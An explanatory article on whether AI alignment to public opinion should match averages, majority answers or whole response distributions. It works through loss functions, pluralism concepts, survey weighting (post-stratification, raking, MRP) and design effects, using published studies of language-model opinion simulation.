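# Matching averages or whole distributions when aligning AI models to public opinion

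## Means, medians, majorities and distributions as summaries of opinion

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. People disagree about values, so whoever aligns a system has to decide whose values count and how to handle the disagreement. Some proposals base these decisions on public opinion, by asking a target population what it thinks and then training or testing the system against the results. The target population is the people whose opinions the system should reflect. These systems are mostly large language models, which produce text by predicting one word after another.

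A developer who aligns a model to public opinion still has to choose what to match. The target can be a single answer to each question, such as the average, the middle answer or the most popular one, or it can be the share of people who chose each option. The choice matters because a nation of moderates and a nation split into two hostile halves can have the same average. Survey statistics supplies most of the tools for thinking about this choice: post-stratification, which reweights a sample so that its groups have their true shares of the population; the design effect, which describes how much precision the reweighting loses; and measures of the distance between two sets of answers.

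### From a survey question to a response distribution

Pew Research Center surveys the American Trends Panel, a standing group of randomly selected US adults. *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (Pew Research Center, 2026) describes a wave in which 9,750 of the 11,184 panelists sampled responded. For a multiple-choice question, the response distribution is the share of people answering who chose each option. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives the distribution for a Pew question about what priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education, for the sake of future generations. "A top priority" drew 53.8%, "an important, but not a top priority" 34.0%, "a lower priority" 8.2% and "should not be done" 3.9%.

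Even this simple division involves some judgement, because some people decline to answer. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 183* (2026) combines "don't know" answers given by phone, refusals and skipped web questions into one category for analysis, which an analyst can leave out or count as an answer. If a tenth of the panel had declined the education question, 53.8% of those who answered would be 48.4% of everyone, and "top priority" would no longer have a majority.

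Computing an average requires converting the answers to numbers. If the four education options are numbered 1 to 4, the mean is about 1.62. This assumes that the gap between "top priority" and "important" is as large as the gap between "lower priority" and "should not be done", but respondents were not asked whether the gaps are equal.

For the model, researchers present the same question with the same lettered options and record the probability that the model assigns to each letter as its next word. These probabilities form the log-probability distribution. Researchers can also have the model answer many times and count the answers. Much of this work uses two question sets. OpinionQA, from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), contains about 1,500 questions from the American Trends Panel, with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. GlobalOpinionQA, from *Towards Measuring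 the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), contains 2,556 questions, with the response distribution of each country surveyed. Of these questions, 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey.

Durmus and colleagues compute the similarity between the model's distribution of answers and a country's on each question, then average over the questions. One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model they tested gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of respondents in the United States, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia chose it.

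### Four targets and the losses that lead to them

The mean is the sum of the numbered answers divided by the number of people. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted in order. The mode is the most common answer, which people often call the majority view even when fewer than half of people chose it. The fourth possible target is the full response distribution, which is the share of people who gave each answer.

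Suppose a survey question uses a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), and 40% of the public answer 1, 25% answer 4 and 35% answer 5. The mean is 0.40 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.35 × 5 = 3.15, a position that nobody holds. The median is 4, because 40% answer below 4 and 65% answer 4 or below. The mode is 1. The same answers can therefore be correctly summarized as "roughly neutral", "support" or "strongly oppose". The mode also depends on how the pollster divides the scale. If 4 and 5 are merged into a single "support" option, that option gets 60%, and the most popular answer changes from opposition to support.

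The way a model is trained determines which of these targets it aims for, often without anyone having specified one. Training adjusts a model to make some penalty, called the loss, as small as possible on average. Suppose the model must give a single answer, and the developer compares it with the answer of each member of the public. The table shows the average penalty for four candidate answers under three common losses.

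| Answer given | Squared error | Absolute error | Share of people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.85 | 2.15 | **0.60** |
| 3.15 | **3.23** | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.95 | **1.55** | 0.75 |
| 5 | 6.65 | 1.85 | 0.65 |

Average squared error, where the error is the gap between the answer and a person's opinion, is lowest at the mean. Its slope at an answer x is twice the difference between x and the mean, so it is zero only at the mean. Average absolute error, which uses the size of the gap without squaring it, is lowest at the median, which here is 4. Raising the answer from any point between 1 and 4 brings it closer to 60% of people and further from 40%. Raising it from 4 brings it closer to 35% and further from 65%. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out both results in general form.

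Counting errors, with a penalty of one for any miss and zero for a hit, leads to the mode, because the most common answer misses the fewest people. A model that varies its answers does worse under this penalty. If it answered 1, 4 and 5 in the same proportions as the public, it would miss a randomly chosen person 65.5% of the time, against 60% for a model that always answers 1. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) report in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* that counting errors is essentially the only loss that recovers the mode of discrete answers. For answers on a continuous scale, they prove that no loss recovers it, even if the distribution has a single peak.

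To match the whole distribution, the model has to output one. Under log loss, it assigns a probability to every option, and its penalty for each person is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that person's answer. In the example, assigning the true shares of 40%, 25% and 35% gives an average penalty of 1.08. Spreading probability equally over all five options, which requires no knowledge of the public, gives 1.61. Putting 90% on the most popular answer and 5% each on answers 4 and 5 gives 1.84, which is worse than the equal spread. The penalty is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody holds.

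Log loss is a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated distribution is the true one. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, call a rule strictly proper when only the true distribution has that lowest value, which is the case for log loss. Under log loss, a model's expected penalty exceeds the minimum by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's, which is never negative and is zero only if the two are identical.

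A proper scoring rule gives the true distribution the best expected score, but other distributions can tie with it unless the rule is strictly proper. Dawid and Musio show that any decision problem yields a proper scoring rule. The model states a distribution, and its score is the loss from the best single answer for that distribution. If the loss is squared error, every distribution with the same mean as the true one ties for the best score. A developer using this rule could therefore see a perfect score from a model that is wrong about everything except the average. This cannot happen with log loss, which is strictly proper. Jo trains a small model on OpinionQA with log loss (also called cross-entropy) for that reason, though a real model with limited data only gets part of the way to the minimum.

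An evaluation can also mislead when its loss doesn't match the target being forecast. Gneiting simulated the daily value of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. One knew the process that generated the data and always forecast its true mean. Another forecast 0.05 every day. Under squared error, the informed forecaster did better, with an error of 5.07 against 7.61. Under absolute error, the constant forecast did slightly better, 0.96 against 0.97, because the median minimizes expected absolute error and the informed forecaster was reporting the mean. When told that absolute error would be used, the informed forecaster could report the median instead, which reduced its error to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that an evaluator must specify the loss or the target in advance. Similarly, "aligned with the public" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which summary of public opinion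 to use.

### Three publics with the same mean

Comparing publics with the same mean is the easiest way to see how much a mean can leave out. Each of these publics averages exactly 3 on the five-point scale.

| Public | Shares at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Median | Mode | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0, 0, 100%, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Split | 50%, 0, 0, 0, 50% | anything from 1 to 5 | 1 and 5 tie | 4 |
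| Even spread | 20% each | 3 | all five tie | 2 |

A model trained to the mean gives the same answer for all three publics. Everyone holds that opinion in the public that agrees, one person in five holds it in the evenly spread public, and nobody holds it in the split public. Training to the median does not solve this, because the median is also the same for the public that agrees and the evenly spread one. In the split public, every value from 1 to 5 has the same average absolute error, so the training loss does not favor any of them.

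Adding a measure of disagreement, such as the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), would distinguish the three publics. But unlike the mean, the variance cannot be made a training target through a loss on one reported number. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler explain that if a summary is the best answer under some loss, merging two populations with the same value of that summary must leave that value unchanged. The variance fails this condition. If everybody in one town answers 1 and everybody in another town of equal size answers 5, each town has a variance of 0, but together they have a variance of 4. A developer who wants a model to reflect disagreement therefore has to train on more than one number at a time, and the full distribution is the natural choice.

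A language model that simulates survey respondents can get the mean and variance of their answers roughly right and still get the shape of the distribution wrong. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compares simulated and human answers to 22 questions. The untuned model ranked the questions fairly well by mean (a correlation of 0.71 with the human ranking) but poorly by variance (0.31). Its answers also varied too little, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10 for humans. Further training on earlier survey answers, known as fine-tuning, raised the average variance to 0.09. Yet a statistical test still found a difference between the simulated and human distributions on 21 of the 22 questions for one fine-tuned model and on all 22 for the other, compared with 20 for the untuned model. The test detects whether a difference exists, not how large it is,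 so these counts do not show that the fine-tuned models are worse than the untuned one.

Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, had ten models repeat an unpublished 2010 experiment in which Korean shoppers said how they would buy instant noodles under 12 different promotions. For the number of packs bought, they compared each model with a baseline that ignores the promotion and always predicts the pooled human distribution. They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far answers must move to turn one distribution into another. Several models came reasonably close to the human means, but even the best model was 1.467 packs away from the human distributions on average, compared with 0.641 for the baseline. The experiment concerned noodle purchases rather than political opinions, but means and spreads are calculated the same way for both.

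Moon and colleagues also asked which of three brands people would pick. Brands have no order, so the answers have no mean or median, and the only single-answer target is the mode, the most popular brand. A baseline that names the most popular brand for each promotion gets the mode right every time. But by Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that ignores the order of options, it was about three times as far from the human answers as the pooled distribution was (0.216 against 0.074). The best model easily beat both baselines, at 0.014, so language models can match distributions in at least some cases.

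### Why a yes/no question changes the contrast

When a question has only two options, the mean determines the whole distribution. Coding yes as 1 and no as 0 makes the mean equal to the share of people who said yes, so if the mean is 0.52, 52% said yes and 48% said no. Minimizing squared error therefore recovers the whole distribution on a yes/no question, whereas on a five-point scale it recovers only the average. Forecasters have long used squared error for this purpose, under the name Brier score.

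On yes/no questions, the median and the mode are also the same, since both are the majority answer. Both are yes whether 52% or 95% of the public says yes. The choice is therefore between matching the majority answer and matching the share who say yes. A model that always says yes matches the majority in both cases, but it overstates support by 48 points in the first and 5 points in the second.

In the noodle experiment, Moon and colleagues asked whether the shopper would buy any of the three brands, and four of the ten models predicted a purchase under every promotion. Their average error was 0.048, which implies that about 95% of the human shoppers intended to buy. A model that always gives the same answer can therefore look accurate when the public is nearly unanimous, but its error would be 0.5 on an evenly divided question. An evaluator who uses mostly lopsided questions will have trouble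 distinguishing a model that predicts the shares accurately from one that predicts only the majority answer.

### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

A model can respect disagreement without reproducing its proportions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic, or able to represent diverse values and perspectives. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. In its invented example, 50% of the public would expand them broadly, 30% would expand them with exemptions and 20% would keep current access.

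Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, political scientists' term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer, so when asked about the streets, it sets out all three positions in one reply. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it.

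Steerable pluralism means that the model faithfully takes on a perspective that someone specifies. If a user tells the model to give priority to access for people with limited mobility, it answers the question consistently from that standpoint, regardless of what the rest of the city thinks.

A model is distributionally pluralistic, in the formal definition of Sorensen and colleagues, if it is as likely to give each response as the reference population is. Asked the question a thousand times, such a model would favour broad expansion in about 500 replies, expansion with exemptions in about 300 and the present arrangement in about 200. Any one reply may still be entirely one-sided.

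Only distributional pluralism needs population shares by definition. Overton pluralism needs a list of positions. A poll can help to draw up the list, for instance by identifying every view with at least 10% support, but once a view is on the list its share no longer matters, and a position with 20% support is covered just as one with 50% is. This can give a fringe view more prominence than its support justifies. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating in the reply how much support each answer has.

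For steerable pluralism, whether a model needs a summary of opinion depends on what the user specifies. An ethical theory or a stated priority may determine the answer without a survey, but a group of people usually will not, because its members disagree. Durmus and colleagues asked their model how someone from Russia would answer a question about sex between unmarried adults. It gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%. Among actual Russian respondents, the figures were about 31% and 42.1%, so the steered model got both the distribution and the order of the two answers wrong.

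Researchers who ask which group a model resembles often compare average responses. Sorensen and colleagues argue for comparing distributions instead, because both groups and models have them. They do not recommend that a model always express opinions in proportion to how common they are, since it would then often repeat harmful opinions that many people hold. They also note that a target population has to be chosen before anything is measured, and that it is unclear which population a general-purpose assistant should match. Even in the streets example, the share holding each opinion would probably differ between residents and the commuters who drive in every morning.

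## Post-stratification and the choice of whose opinions count

After choosing a target population, a developer still has to find out what it thinks, and the people who answer a survey rarely have the same mix of ages and backgrounds as the population. Post-stratification corrects the mismatch. The pollster sorts respondents into cells, each of which is one combination of demographic traits, such as women aged 30 to 44. Everyone in a cell then gets the same weight:

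weight = the cell's share of the population ÷ the cell's share of the sample

Suppose half of the population is under 45, but 80% of the sample is. A policy has the support of 70% of the younger respondents and 40% of the older ones. The raw estimate of support is 0.80 × 70% + 0.20 × 40% = 64%. The weights are 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 0.625 for younger respondents and 0.50 ÷ 0.20 = 2.5 for older ones. In a sample of 1,000, the 800 younger respondents therefore count as 500 people, and so do the 200 older ones. The weighted estimate is 0.50 × 70% + 0.50 × 40% = 55%.

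The raw sample overstated support by nine points because it had too many young people. Weighting changes how much each cell contributes but not the answers inside it, which causes most of weighting's limitations.

### One set of weights for averages and distributions

The same weights correct a whole response distribution, because each option's share is a mean, like the share who say yes to a yes/no question. The table splits the example's remaining responses into "oppose" and "unsure".

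| Answer | Under 45 | 45 and over | Raw sample | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 70% | 40% | 64% | 55% |
| Oppose | 20% | 50% | 26% | 35% |
| Unsure | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

*Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) applies this calculation to a language model's answers. It divides the population into cells by type of residence, age, income and race or ethnicity, estimates a response distribution for each cell, and averages the distributions, weighting each by its cell's share of the population.

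A developer can therefore weight the data whether the target is an average or a distribution, but failing to weight tends to distort a distribution more visibly. In the example, most people support the policy with or without weights, but the unweighted shares are off by nine points. Weighting changes the majority answer only when it moves support across 50%. If 20% of older respondents supported the policy instead of 40%, overall support would be 60% before weighting and 45% after.

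Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, found this pattern in a simulation of annotators, the people who label training examples. Half of the simulated annotators were quick to call a tweet offensive, and half were slow to do so. Each tweet started with six labels from each type, and the researchers then deleted three from the quick type. This left the quick type with a third of the labels instead of half, so its labels got a weight of 1.5 and the slow type's got 0.75. Because the first weight is twice the second, the researchers could correct the data by duplicating every remaining label from the quick type.

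The researchers trained small language models on each version of the data. The models trained on unbalanced labels gave worse estimates of the share of people who would find a tweet offensive, and the error grew as the two types diverged. Duplicating the labels removed nearly all of this extra error. But when the researchers scored only the yes/no verdicts, the balanced and unbalanced versions did about equally well. An evaluation based only on majority answers can therefore miss that the training data came from the wrong mix of people. The correction worked less well for hate speech, which was rarer in the data. It helped on tweets that divided annotators but not on the full set.

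### Raking and multilevel regression for thin cells

The number of cells grows quickly as traits are added. Two sexes, six age groups and the 17 provinces of South Korea make 204 cells, so a survey of 1,000 people would average about five respondents per cell. Statistical offices also often publish totals for each trait but not for every combination of traits.

Raking needs only the separate totals for each characteristic. Suppose a population has equal numbers of younger men, younger women, older men and older women, but a sample of 100 contains 40 younger men and 20 people from each other group. The pollster knows only that half the population is male and half is under 45. The pollster first scales the men down from 60 to 50 and the women up from 40 to 50. This corrects the totals for sex but leaves 58.3 people under 45. Scaling both age groups to 50 then leaves 48.6 men, so the pollster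 adjusts for sex again and keeps alternating until both sets of totals match the population.

Gao, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors*, describe raking as an approximation to post-stratification, and the example shows why. Raking leaves younger men at 29.3% of the weighted sample, although they are 25% of the population. If younger men have unusual opinions, the estimate will be off even though every published total matches. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, found a mismatch of this kind in Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a million fictitious Korean profiles that the chip company NVIDIA released for uses such as simulated surveys.

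Raking may have no solution when the sample is small. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, drew repeated samples from a Korean survey of media use and tried to match the totals for sex, age and education. Raking could not match all the totals at once in 13.5% of the samples of 50 respondents and about 1% of the samples of 100.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) handles thin cells differently. It first fits a statistical model that predicts each cell's opinion from its traits, with a separate effect for each age group, income band, state and so on. The model estimates from the data how much the groups usually differ and keeps the effect for a group with few respondents close to what is typical, which statisticians call partial pooling. MRP then averages the cells' predicted shares, weighting each cell by its population.

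A simple version of partial pooling adds imaginary respondents to every cell. Suppose overall support is 50%, and each cell gets 20 imaginary respondents, 10 of them supporters. A cell with two real respondents, both supporters, then has an estimate of 12 ÷ 22 = 54.5% instead of the raw 100%. A cell with 140 supporters among 200 real respondents has an estimate of 150 ÷ 220 = 68.2%, close to its raw 70%. MRP pulls each cell toward the level its traits predict rather than the overall level, so the estimate for a cell with few respondents, such as older rural women, also draws on the answers of other older people and other rural people.

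Pooling can greatly reduce the number of respondents needed. When Kim estimated media habits, such as using YouTube, in 14 cells defined by sex and age, the multilevel model was as accurate with 100 respondents as separate estimates for each cell were with about 384. But with 800 respondents, the model's 95% intervals contained the true figure only 82% of the time. Pooling also relies on small groups being fairly typical, so a small group with distinctive opinions will look more ordinary than it is.

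Cerina (2025), in *PoSSUM*, used MRP on a sample that was far from representative. Shortly before the 2024 US presidential election, a language model inferred the demographic traits and voting intentions of 1,054 users of the social network X from their posts. After MRP, the estimates had the correct winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, DC). Most of these contests were not close, so the task was easier than the count suggests, but Cerina also found less state-level bias than in most established polls.

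### Where the assumptions break down

Weighting uses the people who answered to represent everyone else in their cell. Simmons and Hare (2023), in *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models*, note that fewer than 10% of people now respond to many high-quality telephone surveys. They consider nonresponse especially harmful when it depends on something pollsters cannot observe, such as an inclination to vote Republican.

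Suppose that older supporters of the policy in the first example are more willing to take surveys than older opponents, so that support is 40% among older respondents but only 30% among all older people. True support in the population is then 50%, but the weighted estimate is still 55%. Weighting raises the effect of the older respondents' 10-point error on the total from two points to five, because they were a fifth of the sample and now count for half. The weighted estimate is still better than the raw 64%, but weighting by age alone will never close the remaining gap, however large the sample. MRP has the same weakness because it is fitted to the same respondents' answers.

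Post-stratification cannot add disagreement within a demographic cell, which is a problem when simulated respondents agree too much. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares European survey respondents with language models that answered as matched personas. Persona information accounted for about 19% of the variation in human answers, but about 70% for Gemini and 73% for GPT-5-mini. Giving each simulated answer the post-stratification weight of its human counterpart changed these figures by about one point or less. People with similar profiles disagreed with one another much more than the simulated respondents did.

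An empty cell is a more obvious problem, since the formula would divide by zero. An online survey, for example, has no offline respondents. In *Using an online sample to estimate the size of an offline population*, Feehan and Cobb (2019) worked around this by asking roughly 15,000 Facebook users in five countries about people they had eaten or spoken with the day before, including whether those people used the internet. People can often observe whether an acquaintance uses the internet, but they are probably much less reliable about that person's views on immigration, so the method would be harder to apply to opinions.

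MRP can fill an empty cell with a prediction, though with some loss of accuracy. When Kim removed all the respondents in one cell and predicted it from the others, the average error was 4.6 points with 800 respondents, compared with 3.0 points when every cell could be sampled. Part of a cell can also be empty, which is easy to miss when the cell's label is broad. Kim's simulated panel used Nemotron-Personas-Korea, which contains nobody under 19. Its "teens" were therefore all 19, while the real survey's were aged 10 to 19, and reweighting the personas could not supply the missing ages. The simulated answers differed by an average of 7.5 points from those of real 19-year-olds and 11.8 points from those of the full teenage cell.

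Official sources give different population totals for post-stratification. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared one set of personas with several Korean sources by sex, age and province. They measured each gap by total variation distance, here the smallest share of personas that would have to change cells to match the source. The distance was 1.81% from the April 2026 resident register and 0.56% from the 2024 census count of Korean nationals. For comparison, a survey of about 2,900 people has a margin of error of 1.81 percentage points.

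The register and the census count different populations, so neither is simply wrong. The register includes Koreans who live abroad and excludes foreign residents, and Korean election pollsters take their population figures from it. The census counts people who live in the country, and its figures can include or exclude foreign residents. In 2024, there were about 1.93 million foreign residents aged 19 or over, who made up 4.3% of that age group in the full census. Statistics cannot determine whether an AI model used in South Korea should reflect their opinions.

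### What weighting gives a small minority

Weighting only restores a group to its true share of the population. If a religious minority is 2% of the population but 0.5% of a sample, each of its respondents gets a weight of about 4. Suppose 90% of the minority and 30% of everyone else oppose a policy. Weighting then raises the estimate of total opposition from 30.3% to 31.2%. The majority still supports the policy, so a model trained to give the majority answer gives the same answer it would if the minority did not exist.

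Matching the average gives a small minority little influence. If every member of a group that makes up 2% of the population moved from 1 to 5 on a five-point scale, the population's mean would rise by only 0.08. A model that matched the full distribution would give the group's answer in about 20 of every 1,000 replies if nobody else gave that answer. But if others gave the same answer for different reasons, the distribution would not distinguish the group from them. A developer who wants the group to have more influence has to choose a rule that gives it more, and defend that choice on grounds other than accuracy.

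### Choosing the benchmark

The usual rule weights everyone in the population equally. This has democratic appeal, and it makes the weighted sample an estimate of what a full count of the population would find. Across countries, however, it gives the largest countries most of the influence. Suppose 60% of people in a country of 80 million support a policy, and 20% do in a country of 1 million. Counting people equally gives 59.5% support. Counting countries equally gives 40%, but gives each person in the small country 80 times the influence of a person in the large one.

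Researchers can make this choice without intending to. The survey behind *Answering the persona, not the person* allocated its cases equally across countries. Weighting by population size would have made the results describe the European population as a whole. The paper deliberately omits that weight because it studies how personas relate to answers. A developer who averages such a survey without weights and describes the result as European opinion has in effect counted every country equally, whatever its population.

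Giving equal weight to groups within a country keeps small groups from disappearing, but the result then depends on how someone draws the groups. In the age example, equal weight for the two groups gives 55% support. If the pollster splits the younger group into ages 18 to 29 and 30 to 44, and both parts still support the policy at 70%, equal weighting gives (70% + 70% + 40%) ÷ 3 = 60%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Population weights avoid this problem because the two parts together keep the younger group's original weight.

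A city might use other rules, such as giving extra weight to the residents a policy affects most or guaranteeing each recognized community a minimum share. These rules may be sensible for a particular decision, but they produce a negotiated target rather than an estimate of public opinion, and a developer should label it as such.

### Why equal weighting came out ahead in Demographic Pluralism

One recent result seems to suggest that equal weights are better even for estimating public opinion. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to predict national response distributions without using any survey answers. They tested their method on 2,088 GlobalOpinionQA questions in 131 countries (28,763 question-country pairs), and separately on a subset about health and the environment.

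For each question, the method divides a country into groups by age and gender, adding education, religion or ethnicity where a language model labels them relevant. This produced about 32 groups on average. A language model writes a persona for each group and usually two or three perspectives that such a person might hold. A second model gives a distribution over the answer options for each perspective, and the method averages these distributions within each group.

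Wu and colleagues compared three ways of combining the groups. Population weighting weights each group by its estimated share of the population, and equal weighting gives every group the same weight. Inverse weighting favors small groups by giving each group a weight proportional to one minus its population share. The table shows the average Jensen-Shannon distance (0 is a perfect match) from the real national distributions on the full set of questions.

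| Model | Population weights | Equal weights | Inverse weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.2884 | **0.2869** | 0.2870 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.2749 | **0.2669** | 0.2670 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2750 | **0.2681** | 0.2682 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2835 | **0.2757** | 0.2758 |

Equal weighting was best for all four models. The differences were small, at 0.5% to 2.9% of the distance, but larger than the variation between repeated runs. By comparison, the method's distances were 12.8% to 24.5% lower than those of Modular Pluralism, an earlier system that combines models trained on text from different communities. On the health and environment questions, equal weighting did better for three models and practically tied for the fourth. But with a distance that accounts for the order of the options, population weighting did slightly better for two models on those questions.

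Equal and inverse weighting give near-identical results because they assign nearly the same weights. In a Belgian example with 29 groups, equal weighting gives every group 3.4%, and the inverse formula gives them between 3.2% and 3.6%, while the population weights run from about 0.02% to 11.7%. The study therefore compares population weighting with two nearly identical alternatives.

To explain the advantage, Wu and colleagues checked whether the model made larger errors for larger groups. In low-resource countries, errors were 13.8% larger for the third of groups with the highest weights than for the third with the lowest. In high-resource countries, the gap was only 1.8%. If large groups have the worst estimates, population weighting gives those estimates the most influence.

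This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers measured each group's error against the whole country's distribution rather than the group's own. An accurate estimate for a group that disagrees with the rest of the country would therefore count as an error. Still, large groups make up more of the national total, so accurate estimates for them should usually be closer to the national distribution. The estimates for large groups were slightly further away, which suggests something was wrong with them. A separate check against real respondents also suggests the estimates were inaccurate. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance between the estimates and the groups' actual answers was 0.267.

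The population weights were also only approximate. Wu and colleagues had separate totals for age and gender, education, religion and ethnicity, so they multiplied the shares together as if the traits were independent. In the Belgian example, this gives Christian women over 65 the same education levels as Christian men aged 15 to 64, with about 46% of each group in the highest category. The real figures are unlikely to match, because higher education expanded greatly during those women's lifetimes. The education data also did not cover people over 64. Wu and colleagues then used a language model to remove combinations it classified as implausible, which eliminated about half of the groups with any weight. They acknowledge that multiplying separate totals does not recover the true size of each group.

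Post-stratification is still sound in principle, because a country's response distribution is exactly the population-weighted sum of its groups' distributions. With correct group sizes and opinions, population weighting would have a distance of zero, so equal weighting can do better only when some of those inputs are wrong. For example, suppose two groups make up 80% and 20% of a country, with true support of 60% and 30%, so that national support is 54%. If a model correctly estimates 30% for the small group but estimates 80% for the large one, population weighting gives 70% and equal weighting gives 55%. Equal weighting is within one point of the true figure because it gives the wrong estimate less weight.

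Applying the three rules to each group's real answers would help show how much of the problem comes from the group sizes and how much from the model's estimates. The balance may also shift with stronger models, since the four in the study were small. But a developer with survey data for each cell has little reason to abandon population weights because of this result. The result also doesn't support equal weighting as a matter of fairness, which Wu and colleagues caution against. Their test measured closeness to the national distribution, in which every person counts once. A developer who believes that groups should count equally whatever their size would need a different benchmark, because a model that followed that rule perfectly could score badly on this one.

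## Design effects and how precisely the target is known

Weighting corrects an unbalanced sample but makes estimates somewhat less precise. In the age example, 200 older respondents count as 500 people, so a few unusual answers among them move the national estimate more than they would in a balanced sample. The design effect measures this loss of precision as the variance of an estimate under the survey's actual design, divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. The number of respondents divided by the design effect is the effective sample size, which is the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise.

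Pollsters usually express precision as a margin of error. For a share near 50%, the 95% margin is about 98 points divided by the square root of the effective sample size. An effective sample of 1,000 gives a margin of 3.1 points, and halving that margin requires a sample four times as large.

### Kish's formula for weights

The statistician Leslie Kish, who coined the term "design effect" in 1965, gave a formula that needs only the weights. Suppose n people answer independently, their answers y all have the same variance σ², and each person has a fixed weight w. The weighted mean is Σwy ÷ Σw, and its variance is σ²Σw² ÷ (Σw)². An unweighted mean of n answers has a variance of σ² ÷ n. Dividing the first variance by the second gives:

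design effect = nΣw² ÷ (Σw)²

This equals the mean of the squared weights divided by the square of the mean weight. The mean of the squared weights is the square of their mean plus their variance, so the design effect is 1 plus the ratio of the variance to the squared mean. Statisticians write this as 1 + CV², where CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. If everyone has the same weight, the design effect is 1.

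The formula becomes simpler with post-stratification. Let q be a cell's share of the population and p its share of the sample. A fraction p of respondents has the weight q ÷ p, so the mean weight is Σq = 1 and the mean squared weight is Σp(q ÷ p)². Therefore:

design effect = Σq² ÷ p = 1 + Σ(q − p)² ÷ p

The final sum is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the population's composition is from the sample's. The second step holds because expanding the square gives Σq² ÷ p − 2Σq + Σp, which equals Σq² ÷ p − 1 since p and q each sum to 1.

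In the age example, the population is split 50/50 and the sample 80/20. The design effect is 0.25 ÷ 0.80 + 0.25 ÷ 0.20 = 0.3125 + 1.25 = 1.56, so the 1,000 respondents give the same precision as a simple random sample of 640, and the margin of error rises from 3.1 points to 3.9. The older group contributes 1.25 of the 1.56, although it is a fifth of the sample. Because the weights are the same for every answer option, Kish's formula gives the same effective sample size for an average and for each share in a response distribution.

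### When the formula overstates the loss

Kish's formula overstates the loss of precision when the weighting traits predict people's answers. In a simple random sample, part of the error comes from chance differences in how many older and younger people respond. Weighting to known population totals removes that part and leaves only the error from disagreement within each group. The variance of the weighted estimate is Σq²v ÷ (np), where q is a group's share of the population, p is its share of the sample, v is the variance of answers within it, and n is the sample size.

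In the example, 70% of younger and 40% of older respondents support the policy, so v is 0.21 for the younger group and 0.24 for the older one. The true design effect is then 1.48, rather than the 1.56 given by Kish's formula, and the sample is as precise as a simple random sample of 677 people rather than 640. The difference is much larger when opinion varies sharply by age. If 95% of the young and 5% of the old support the policy, Kish's formula still gives 1.56, but the true design effect is 0.30, so the lopsided sample of 1,000 is as precise as a simple random sample of about 3,400.

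The formula can also understate the loss if the underrepresented group is more divided than the rest. Suppose all younger people support the policy and older people divide evenly. All of the uncertainty then comes from the 200 older respondents, and the true design effect is 1.67. Because the true design effect depends on the answers, it differs from question to question, and a single published figure for a survey is an approximation.

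### Repeated ratings from the same people

Preference training needs a different calculation because developers often collect many ratings from each person. Someone who likes short responses tends to keep choosing them, so the fiftieth rating from that person adds less information than the first rating from somebody new.

Suppose each person gives m ratings, each with variance σ², and any two ratings from the same person have correlation ρ. The variance of the person's total is mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², because there are m ratings and m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different ratings. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the person's average, which is (σ² ÷ m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The average of m independent ratings would have a variance of σ² ÷ m, so the design effect, the ratio of these two variances, is 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

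With 50 ratings per person and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, so 10,000 ratings from 200 people are worth about 2,900 independent ratings. The same number of ratings collected from 1,000 people, ten from each, would be worth about 6,900. Collecting more ratings from the original 200 people helps only up to a limit, because one person's ratings are never worth more than 1 ÷ ρ = 20 independent ratings, or 4,000 for the whole group. If the raters also need weights like those in the age example, the two design effects roughly multiply, to 5.4, and the original 10,000 ratings are worth about 1,900.

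The correlation ρ also reflects lasting differences in taste, which matter to a developer who cares about disagreement. If ρ were zero, everyone would have the same probability of choosing a given kind of response. If people choose the shorter response half the time on average, a ρ of 0.05 means that individual rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about 11 points. Larger differences between people also mean that the developer needs to recruit more of them.

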